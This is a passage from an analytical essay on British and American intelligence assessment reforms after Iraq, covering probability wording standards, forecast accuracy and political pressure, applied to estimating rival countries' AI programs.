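The rule on worst cases is the most direct protection against worst-case error, but it works only if later papers that use the estimate repeat the warning, as Butler's committee had asked. In the chip example, every later paper would have to say that 200,000 was the maximum, reached only if the rival served no customers. The required review of past judgments could catch a missing warning if the reviewer had time to trace the figure to its origin.

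The changes at SIS are harder to judge because the government did not say whether the officers who checked sources had regained their independence from those who ran them. A senior overseer may have little influence if the people below him still answer to a team that needs results. The new challenge team also had other duties, including regular papers on unstable countries and on threats expected in the coming year. It could therefore be too busy to challenge a paper on AI, or reluctant to question a threat it had highlighted.

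Butler's committee also suggested appointing a distinguished scientist as a part-time adviser at the Cabinet Office to challenge accepted views. The government declined because it already had a chief scientific adviser, though it did add an officer with scientific experience to the weapons team. For assessing AI programs, this was probably a missed opportunity, since an adviser who works nearby can question a doubtful technical claim before it reaches the final draft.

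A less noticed change was to collection priorities. Before the war, Iraq's weapons had been in the highest category for collection, while its politics were in the third. The JIC took steps to bring the priority of political intelligence on a given area closer to that of intelligence on threats.

In *Intelligence and the Iraqi Threat* (2004), Michael Herman, a former secretary of the JIC, called the Butler Review the first report of its kind to concentrate on intelligence. Ten years later he judged that officials had been uncertain about the main facts but had not insisted on their uncertainty. He thought it an open question whether intelligence can ever challenge conventional wisdom when the political stakes are high. If it can't, procedural reforms will probably help most in the years before a crisis, while people are still willing to change their minds.

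### What remains in 2026

Several of the reforms survive in some form. The Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis is now called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment and is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the team's skills guide for analysts, is meant to become a formal qualification. Under the framework, even mid-level analysts should challenge customers who try to influence an assessment improperly, and experts should make sure that decision-makers have understood unwelcome warnings. These standards are sensible, but a guide cannot show how analysts behave under pressure from an angry minister.

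The JIC's chair now holds the rank of permanent secretary, the top grade in most government departments, so the agency heads are less likely to outrank him or her. The chair also runs the organization that usually writes the JIC's drafts. This makes one person responsible for the whole process, but a chair may find it hard to reject work by his or her own staff.

Butler's committee also wanted the deputy chief of defence intelligence normally to be an intelligence specialist. According to the Ministry of Defence's job advertisement *Deputy Chief Defence Intelligence*, the deputy now leads the ministry's all-source analysis profession and sets its standards. It is harder to tell from outside whether the JIC still has its challenge team or how often its chair records dissent.

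Official descriptions of Britain's intelligence machinery contain little about how it assesses foreign AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation has advertised for an analyst with demonstrable expertise in science and technology, who would combine many kinds of sources and help decision-makers on national security and economic growth. Assessing foreign AI would fit that job. But the advertisement shows only that the organisation wants such expertise, and a general technologist might not know much about training large models.

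### One agreed text or recorded dissent

Britain still prefers one agreed text to the American practice of recording dissent. British officials told Butler's committee that papers that set out both sides without reaching a conclusion did not help ministers. The committee replied that American confidence ratings and notes of dissent might keep readers from attaching too much certainty to a judgment. It left the choice to the intelligence community.

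The case of the aluminum tubes Iraq tried to buy is good evidence for the British method. British experts knew the tubes would need substantial re-engineering before they could work in uranium centrifuges, and early reports had suggested they were for rockets. In March 2002 the JIC wrote that it had no definitive intelligence of a nuclear purpose. The American estimate that October adopted the CIA's view and recorded the objections of specialists elsewhere in the government. The agreed British text was therefore closer to the truth than the main American one. A likely reason is that doubters have more power to weaken the wording of the main text when their agreement is needed than when they are given a footnote.

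An agreed text can, however, hide disagreement. Brian Jones put his objections in writing to his managers, but readers of the government's public dossier that month could not have known that its language troubled his analysts. An agreed text can also express disagreement so subtly that readers miss it. Some readers of JIC papers thought that "intelligence indicates" meant something different from "intelligence shows", but the drafters had no agreed glossary.

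Suppose a single source reports that a rival laboratory has a model that can improve itself without human help. Seven agencies find the report plausible, but an eighth, the only one with AI specialists, thinks the source has misunderstood an ordinary experiment. The JIC might write that the laboratory "may have made significant progress", which would hide both the strength of the objection and the expertise behind it. An American estimate could record that most agencies accept the report, that the specialists reject it, and why. Recording the dissent would therefore make the weakness of the claim clearer, provided it appeared beside the main judgment and not in a footnote that a busy president would skip.

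Dissent can also expose an underestimate. If seven agencies dismissed the report but the specialists thought it credible, an agreed text might play down the most informed warning in the government. The British rule of 2005 only partly protects against this, because the chair adds a note to the paper only when members fail to agree. Objections that members settle by softening the wording appear only in the minutes. A better rule for AI would be to print any serious technical objection from the relevant experts, even when the committee has agreed on a text. The experts would also have to see the original report, which Jones's analysts did not see.

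## The 2004 US intelligence law and the Director of National Intelligence

The U.S. Congress reorganized American intelligence in December 2004, when it passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The Robb-Silberman Commission reported three months later, and the Act was shaped more by the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which had found that the CIA and the FBI did not share what they knew about the hijackers. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Report 108-359* (2004), which accompanied an early version of the bill, described the aim as replacing a Cold War structure with an integrated one that could use every kind of intelligence against terrorism and other threats.

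Most of the Act deals with matters like airport screening, borders and terrorist financing. Only three short sections deal directly with how analysts reason, and the Iraq failure also influenced these, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, an essay by a former supervisor of CIA analysts. Congress was responding to two failures with different causes. Several agencies held pieces of information before September 11 that nobody put together, whereas before the Iraq war the agencies combined their information and most of them drew the wrong conclusion. Appointing someone to coordinate the agencies is a more obvious remedy for the first problem than for the second.

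### What the Act changed

Until 2005, one person ran the CIA and loosely coordinated the other intelligence agencies. Defense One (2026) notes that these directors spent most of their time on the CIA, because both their staff and their problems came from there, and that about 20 panels over 50 years had recommended ending this conflict of interest. The 2004 Act split the job and barred the DNI from running the CIA at the same time.

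The split matters for estimates because the NIC now answers to someone outside the CIA. In 2002 the CIA's director presided over an estimate in which his own analysts and the Energy Department's specialists disagreed about the aluminum tubes. A DNI has less reason to favor the CIA in such a dispute, which could matter if the CIA's analysts and the Energy Department's computer scientists disagreed about a Chinese training run.

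The DNI's powers are limited. The Act requires the president to respect the existing responsibilities of Cabinet secretaries, and most of the large agencies belong to the Pentagon. Several former officials have said that a DNI's success depends heavily on informal influence, including closeness to the president. That dependence gives a DNI a reason to avoid bringing the president unwelcome estimates.

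The three sections on analysis are short enough to summarize in a table.

| Section | What it requires of the DNI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1017, alternative analysis | Set up a process, with someone in charge, to ensure that agencies challenge their own information and conclusions "as appropriate", for example with red teams | Which papers need a challenge, and what happens if the challengers disagree with the authors |
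| 1019, analytic integrity | Make someone responsible for ensuring that finished papers are timely, objective, independent of politics, soundly reasoned and based on all available sources | Whether anyone corrects a faulty paper before the president reads it |
| 1020, objectivity | Choose an official in the DNI's own office, usually called the ombudsman, to advise its analysts, settle disputes and look into complaints of bias or politicization | What the ombudsman can do if the pressure comes from the DNI |

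Section 1019, the most detailed, bars the person responsible for integrity from helping to produce any finished paper and requires them to review a selection of papers regularly. They should check whether each paper they review described the reliability of its sources, expressed its uncertainties properly, separated evidence from assumptions and, where appropriate, considered alternatives. A reviewer who did this would probably notice if a paper on a rival's AI program had left out the assumption behind its chip count. But the reviews cover finished papers, so the president might already have acted on the faulty one.

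Congress has since added to these provisions. Section 1019 now requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis, and a 2022 provision in the notes to the U.S. Code requires the DNI to set a policy on training in analytic standards. The survey could reveal pressure that individual analysts are afraid to report, though Congress assigned it to the same official, whom the DNI chooses.

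### Whether analysis improved

Thomas Fingar, the first deputy DNI for analysis, who also chaired the NIC, makes the fullest case that it did. In *From Mandate to Results* (2024), he describes hiring Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, a diplomatic historian from Georgetown University, to lead a new directorate for analytic integrity and standards. Her staff evaluated all the agencies' work on selected topics and set up joint training for new analysts. The smaller agencies generally welcomed the training, but resistance in one of the largest was almost insurmountable. Fingar thought common training mattered because agencies tended to disparage one another's work, and few would rely on a paper they did not trust.

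His office also helped analysts find one another. It revived a directory of their expertise and built A-Space, an online workspace where they could share drafts and secret reports. More than 100 analysts helped develop it, and within weeks over 90% were using it, although use was voluntary. A new Library of National Intelligence let analysts discover that a secret report existed and who was allowed to read it, even if they could not read it themselves. These tools could be especially useful for AI, since the agencies probably have few specialists, who may not know of each other. They would have only partly helped Brian Jones, the British weapons expert, who knew that a crucial report on Iraq existed but could not get permission to read it.

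Fingar concedes that most of the required standards repackaged methods analysts already used. He was also judging his own work, and the CIA journal that published his article acknowledged that its special issue on the Act contained nothing by critics. His directorate surveyed policymakers each year about how well it served them. The surveys provided useful feedback, but policymakers can be satisfied with an estimate that later proves wrong.

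The Act required an annual report to Congress on the quality of analysis, and he decided that his office would combine the results for all the agencies, to avoid comparisons that might cause resentment. This probably made the agencies more willing to accept criticism. But if the one agency with real expertise on AI were doing poor work, Congress could not learn that from a combined report.

Supporters also point to recorded dissent and the ombudsman. The ombudsman was the clearer addition, since the 2002 estimate on Iraq had already recorded objections about the aluminum tubes. At most, the new standards made dissent easier to express or harder to ignore.

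Critics have argued that Congress mostly changed the organization chart. Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East from 2000 to 2005, argued in his book *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011) that the reorganization satisfied a public demand for visible change after September 11 without addressing the main causes of failure. He drew partly on his experience of the Iraq war, which he thought the Bush administration had chosen for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, has argued from the long history of surprise attacks that failures are endemic to intelligence, because uncertainty remains however the agencies are organized. In a 2015 article, John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, found little sign that the DNI's office had improved analysis.

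A public record of how accurate estimates were before and after 2004 would come closest to settling the matter, but neither side had one. On Iraq, the critics seem to have the better argument, because the specialists who were right about the tubes had already taken part in the estimate.

Coordination may matter more for AI, because one agency might hold records of chip purchases, another pictures of power stations, and a third an intercepted conversation about a failed training run. An analyst who saw only the first two could easily overestimate the program. In 2026 The Cipher Brief credited the reforms with solving many integration problems, but noted that Congress had designed them for a world shaped by September 11.

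Some critics want to shrink or abolish the office. Senator Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has called for the office's staff to return to their home agencies, according to The Washington Times (2026). That might move people from supervising intelligence work to doing it, but it would also leave fewer people to settle disputes between the agencies.

### The Venezuela assessment and the firings of 2025

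The clearest recent test of the Act's protections came in early 2025, when the White House asked the NIC whether Venezuela's government was directing or enabling the activities of the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. In February the NIC judged this unlikely. The administration wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, and a link between the gang and a foreign government would have helped justify this.

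According to Just Security, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, told the leaders of the National Intelligence Council (NIC) to revise the assessment so that it could not be "used against the DNI or POTUS". The April version softened the language but kept the original judgment. In early May, Gabbard's office released that version under the Freedom of Information Act, and within days she fired the NIC's acting chair and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff said she had removed these "Biden holdovers" for "politicizing intelligence". Gabbard had earlier described the leak of the February assessment in similar terms.

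The timing makes it hard to believe that the firings were unrelated to the assessment, although a new DNI can have legitimate reasons to replace senior officials, and analysts can be biased. The judgment remained in place after the request for changes, which is some evidence that the analysts and their leaders took their standards seriously. But the people responsible for it lost their jobs, and nothing in sections 1017, 1019 or 1020 protects an analyst from dismissal.

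Gabbard also moved the NIC, and the office that prepares the president's daily intelligence brief, from CIA headquarters to her own. There is a reasonable case for this, because the NIC has belonged to the DNI since 2005 and had been working in the building of the agency whose view prevailed on the tubes. But she also added a review group that reportedly examines sensitive assessments before the agencies formally discuss them. A reviewer at that stage could change a judgment before the other agencies had seen the original, so they would not know to object.

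On April 30, 2025, Gabbard announced a 25% reduction in the office's staff, having closed some of its centers without explaining what would replace them. At his confirmation hearing the following year, Clayton compared the office to a board of directors that coordinates agencies, resolves disputes and sets priorities, according to MeriTalk. A small office could do that, but it would have more trouble reviewing papers in detail, as section 1019 requires, particularly if the papers were about AI and the reviewers had no technical training.

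The law still requires an ombudsman, but outsiders can't tell how much staff the post has kept or whether anyone took the Venezuela dispute there. In the best-known case, in January 2021, the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told senators about problems in the analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He reported that officials had delayed and reworded analysis of Russia. He also found that some analysts had held back their views on China because they disliked the administration's policies. Political bias can therefore cause underestimation as well as worst-case error, and it can come from analysts as well as their superiors.

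An ombudsman can expose such problems but cannot change a paper. In the Venezuela case he would also have had to investigate the staff of the person who appointed him. An analyst deciding whether to complain about pressure over a Chinese AI estimate would have to consider that, and would presumably remember what happened to the NIC's leaders.

In June 2026, the year after the firings, Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting DNI. Senate Republican leader John Thune said the country did "not need a weaponized" DNI, according to Lawfare. The Washington Examiner's *Director of National Intelligence losing relevance in the post-9/11 era* interpreted the choice as a sign of Trump's low opinion of the job. Clayton, Trump's nominee for the permanent post, promised the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) "timely, independent, unbiased intelligence" in written answers before his hearing. This was before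 he had the second job that would make the promise harder to keep.

### Clayton's two jobs

In October 2026 Clayton took on that second job, leading the Super Intelligence Force, which aims to keep America ahead in AI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The 2004 Act forbids placing the DNI within the Executive Office of the President, presumably to keep some distance between intelligence and policy, but in his new role Clayton works directly for the White House on policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that the head of intelligence will now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

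The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It will exist for 120 days, so its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around mid-February 2027. Wiles can extend the force or transfer its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which cites a copy of the charter obtained by Politico. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to the same article.

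The task force's reported tasks do not include estimating Chinese AI, so it may have little direct influence on the NIC's work. The NDTV article *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. But the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is a member, and any recommendation about how strictly to regulate American laboratories will depend partly on how close their Chinese competitors are.

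There is a good argument for giving both jobs to one person. The agencies have long lacked people who understand advanced technology. Clayton, a lawyer with no background in the tech industry, now has a reason to talk regularly with the companies that build frontier models. The force is developing a system for those companies to warn the government about security breaches and other incidents. Analysts who learn how American models fail, and how much work it takes developers to fix them, should be better at judging claims about Chinese models. For example, they might doubt a report of a flawless secret system, or recognize an odd security incident abroad as a sign of an unusually capable model.

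However, the people who provide this expertise have their own interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser, will lead the force's risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also continues to advise the president, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Companies may be less candid with an official who could subject them to enforcement, or may want to persuade him that strict rules would help China.

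The argument against the arrangement is that the country's chief estimator now has a stake in what the estimates conclude. Clayton has said publicly that "the risk of not being first is high" and that falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). NPR reported that he has also rejected a pause in AI development because other countries are continuing their work. He may well be right, but an estimate that China was close, rather than years behind, would strengthen his case against a pause. This makes worst-case error more likely even if Clayton never asks anyone to change an estimate, because the NIC's analysts know what their director has said.

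Clayton's stake could also lead him to underestimate Chinese progress. If a Chinese laboratory overtook the Americans, he would have to tell the president that the force he leads had failed in its main task. He would therefore have reason to stress the Chinese threat when arguing for speed and to play it down when reporting on his own success. This shifting bias is harder to correct for than that of a company whose interest always favors the same conclusion. If Clayton reported that China was 18 months behind, a reader could not easily tell whether he was speaking against his own interest.

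The Justice Department has since formed a related task force, announced on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its purposes include protecting America's lead from misuse of AI by foreign states, and it will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's force. Its investigations could give analysts good evidence of what Chinese laboratories are trying to steal. But prosecutors look for theft, and analysts can infer little from a list of thefts about what those laboratories can build themselves.

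Clayton could reduce the conflict by letting the NIC's chair approve estimates of foreign AI without consulting him. But he could still dismiss the chair, and the events of 2025 have made that threat credible. Two of the remedies Just Security proposed after the Venezuela case would help more, because they do not depend on the DNI's restraint. Congress could require the agencies to disclose significant changes that political appointees make to major assessments. It could also create a review board outside the DNI's office to hear analysts' complaints. Congress's intelligence committees would then see both the analysts' original odds that a rival was about to take the lead in AI and the odds the president received.

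## Standards for stating probability and confidence

Congress could compare the odds in two versions of an estimate only if analysts stated odds and readers understood them. In 1951, the CIA's Board of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who ran the board for most of the 1950s and 1960s, what odds that meant. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%.

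Ten years later a similar misunderstanding affected the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Military planners put its chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in their report to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table that matched phrases to odds. They began with 11 phrases but cut the list to five because they decided that intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30%, and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could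 estimate, and they forbade adjectives in front of it. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and he never got the agencies to adopt it. David Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms.

Kent's office also tried to keep readers from mistaking assumptions for findings. It once had to produce tables showing how a country might divide nuclear material it did not yet have among weapons it had not yet designed. It printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text. Such a warning might have helped later readers of Britain's worst-case figures for Iraq.

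### The American and British scales

The American agencies now have a common scale for stating probability in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), their standard for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the directive in 2007 and revised it as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a similar scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, whose *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version.

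| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
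| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The British bands have gaps between them, so no British term covers 7% or 52%, whereas the American bands are continuous. A more important difference is near the middle of the scale. American analysts would call a 40% chance that a rival has a secret laboratory "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more alarming. The British phrase also puts an adjective before "possibility", which Kent had forbidden. Since the two countries share a lot of intelligence, their analysts should give each other numerical probabilities.

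ICD 203 requires all analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments.
3. Separate the underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgments.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.
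5. Address what matters to the reader and what the judgment implies.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how judgments have changed since earlier papers, or why they have not.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use charts, maps and other visual information where they help.

The third standard requires analysts to explain how a judgment would change if a key assumption proved wrong. An analyst who assumed that all of a rival's chips were training new models would also have to give an estimate without that assumption. Under the eighth standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. This is good advice for a timid analyst, but it is in some tension with the Robb-Silberman Commission's complaint that analysts too rarely admitted they had too little evidence to judge.

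The directive also requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is, while analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. An analyst who has tossed a coin a thousand times and one who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but the first has much better grounds. Readers can easily confuse the two ideas in a sentence such as "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely," so ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

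### A sentence from 2002, rewritten

The key judgments of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq included the flat statement that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Under ICD 203, the part about chemical weapons might have read like this:

> Iraq probably has some chemical weapons (55–80%). We have low confidence in this judgment because we have little specific information about a stockpile, and UN inspectors have not worked in Iraq since 1998. We assume that Iraq kept the materials it has failed to account for. If it destroyed them without keeping good records, it probably has no usable weapons. Reliable testimony from someone who helped destroy them would lower our estimate.

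The percentage is only a guess at what a careful analyst could have defended at the time. A reader of this version would have learned that the chance of Iraq having no chemical weapons was at least one in five, and that the judgment depended on an assumption about missing records. Biological weapons would have needed a separate judgment, because the evidence for them came largely from the refugee who described mobile laboratories, and American intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves.

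But the same analysts could have followed the rules on wording and still misled readers. The 2002 estimate already listed confidence levels, and it put Iraq's possession of these weapons under "high confidence". Under the new rules, the analysts could have written that Iraq "almost certainly" had the weapons and, in the next sentence, that their confidence was high. The rewritten passage is better because its sentences about evidence and assumptions give a skeptical reader something to question.

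### How readers understand the words

A standard vocabulary helps only if readers know it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each participant read eight statements from American intelligence reports that used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each statement, they gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey. One group saw only the words. The others could click on a table of the ICD 203 ranges, hover over the words to see the range, or read the range in brackets after the words.

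The researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered between them, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words, 39% for those given the clickable table, and 66% for those who saw numbers in brackets. Fewer than half the participants given the table opened it, and those who did averaged 44%, perhaps because they checked it for only about two of the eight statements. A glossary at the back of an estimate would probably help little more than the table did.

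These participants were not ministers or generals, who may know the scale. But the experiment is a strong reason to print the numbers beside the words every time, which ICD 203 doesn't require. The UK government prefers words because it doesn't want readers to think judgments are more precise than they are. Wintle and colleagues mention a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts objected to numbers for much the same reason, then got used to them.

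"Unlikely" caused the most misunderstanding. Participants' average best estimates for it were 29% in the context of a report and 22% without that context, although the American range goes up to 45%. If analysts thought there was a 40% chance that a rival had a secret AI program and called it "unlikely", many readers would take that to mean something closer to 25%. Kent had also warned that calling an important 30% chance "improbable" would probably sound more negative than the analyst intended.

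Putting the number before the word is a partial remedy. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for food safety experts, describes an experiment in which people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at the far end of the range or beyond it. The answers of people who read "20% chance (unlikely)" fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one.

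*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, which a former analyst wrote for The Cipher Brief while Tulsi Gabbard was cutting the DNI's staff, proposed replacing ICD 203's seven probability bands with four. The analyst had written or edited thousands of assessments and thought that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. If that is typical, the official scale matters less than its prominence suggests. The analyst also complained that the scale asks people to judge probability in steps of five percentage points, but this is mostly wrong, since "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points.

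A four-band scale would be easier to remember, but its bands would average 25 percentage points each. A 2% chance of a rival's secret breakthrough could easily share a band with a 20% chance, even though a government might reasonably respond to them quite differently. Analysts also seem able to make finer distinctions. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of similar events can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability.

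Another article in The Cipher Brief proposes updating the standards to suit officials who read dashboards rather than long papers and analysts who use AI tools. Analysts would record which model they used, what data they gave it and how they prompted it. The article also warns that high-quality graphics can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. A polished map of a rival's data centers could have that effect, particularly if it marked confirmed and suspected sites in the same color.

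### Whether reviewers agree about quality

The DNI's office has reviewers score papers against the nine standards. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different reviewers would give the same paper the same score. Its 15 raters, who held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities, had two hours of training and then each rated 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. They used the office's scoring guide, without the standard on explaining changes from earlier papers.

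The researchers measured agreement among raters as a reliability score from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or more is good. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.37. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging six raised it to 0.77. Dropping the standard on visual information raised reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters, presumably because raters had trouble agreeing on whether a report needed a chart.

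Professional reviewers might agree more than these raters did, although real reports are harder to judge than self-contained puzzles. At least three people who know something about AI should probably score any important paper on a rival's AI program. Even reliable scores would not show that high-scoring papers are more accurate. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the agencies adopted their ideas of good practice on the authority of respected insiders and mostly never tested them. They think some of these practices could be making analysis worse.

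### How accurate the forecasts are

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, but the finished reports omitted these numbers. Barnes was studying his own unit, but experts from outside it decided which forecasts had come true.

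The analysts gave events that happened a probability above 50%, and events that didn't a probability below 50%, in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074. Someone who forecast the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240.

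The analysts were also fairly well calibrated: events they gave a 75% chance happened roughly 75% of the time. When they erred, they were usually too cautious, particularly on hard or important questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could score 2,013. They again found that the analysts were well calibrated but too cautious, and saw no sign that the analysts did well mainly because the questions were easy.

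Other officials have done much worse. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied about 2,000 national security officials and found that they were overconfident. According to ScienceBlog, they were more overconfident than the ordinary citizens in a large forecasting project. Friedman also trained the officials in assessing uncertainty, and several military colleges have since added this training to their core courses, according to *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (Olson, 2025).

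The two results are compatible because Friedman tested officials' intuitive judgments, while managers reviewed the Canadian forecasts and other experts often commented on them. Friedman concludes that governments should rely on organizational procedures rather than intuition. This is a reasonable argument for keeping rules like ICD 203, even if nobody has shown which of its nine standards are effective. Friedman's results also suggest that officials could draw overconfident conclusions from a cautious estimate of a rival's AI program.

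### The dispute over confidence ratings

In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates of the probability ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama later said he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that analysts can always reduce such a range to one number without losing anything logically. Suppose a president finds a 40% estimate and a 90% estimate equally credible. Across many such cases, bin Laden would be in the compound 65% of the time, so the president should decide as if the chance were 65%.

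Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far new information might move a probability estimate. If another month of surveillance would probably raise a 65% estimate to 95% or lower it to 20%, waiting could be worthwhile. If nothing the agency could collect would change the estimate much, the president may as well decide now. A label such as "moderate confidence" doesn't distinguish between these situations.

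Friedman still wanted agencies to discuss confidence. In a radio interview with WUSF (2014), he said analysts should have given Obama one weighted average of their views and stated separately how much confidence they had in it. He thought Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates by calling the odds 50-50.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the answer. In one experiment, each part affected national security professionals' views of high-stakes decisions differently. In another, inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell the parts apart. Reporting confidence as a single word therefore omits information that readers can use.

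The economist John Kay disputes their account of Obama's thinking. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, he argues that Obama did not conclude the odds were 50-50, but recognized that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay may well be right about Obama. His argument also applies to AI estimates, since a figure of 30% for a secret program can look like a measurement even if it is little more than a hunch. But a president who orders a raid, or declines to, is acting on some view of the odds whether or not anyone writes it down. It seems better to state the number and say how little evidence supports it.

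The British system already partly meets the criticism. British analysts still give a single confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which combines the quality of the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. But they also briefly state in writing what is causing the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what could reduce it. Under the UK guidance, confidence can also indicate how likely a judgment is to change. For a paper on a rival's AI program, the written statement about uncertainty would be more useful than the rating.

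### Why rare questions are so hard to score

Calibration is measurable only for questions that come up often and get clear answers. Mandel and Barnes could score only 39% of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian unit's reports. They left out conditional forecasts, explanations of past or current events, forecasts without numbers, and forecasts with unclear outcomes. A judgment that a rival has a secret AI program would probably not have qualified, because it describes the present and might never get a clear answer.

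Suppose one agency puts the chance that a rival has a secret frontier AI program at 5% and another puts it at 30%. If the program turns out not to exist, the result barely favors the lower estimate, since both agencies gave it less than an even chance. If it does exist, the 30% estimate looks better, but a 5% chance should still come true one time in 20. Twenty similar cases would be more informative, because about one program should exist if the lower estimate is right and about six if the higher one is. No agency has 20 such cases to learn from, and it may never find out whether it was right about even one, because failing to find a program does not prove that there isn't one.

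An agency could instead score its analysts on smaller questions, such as whether a Chinese laboratory will release a model with a certain ability by June. A good record would justify trusting the analysts somewhat more, but it would be much weaker evidence of how well they can judge work that the laboratory is hiding, because they would not have the public releases that helped them before.

The agency should also be careful about using its record on ordinary questions to correct its other estimates. Mandel and Barnes found that they could improve the Canadian forecasts afterward by making them more extreme, such as by changing 75% to 90%. They warned other organizations not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts. If the agency applied the adjustment to estimates of a secret AI program, it could turn a weakly supported "likely" into a "very likely", and later results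 might never reveal the mistake.

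## Red teams, devil's advocates and other alternative analysis

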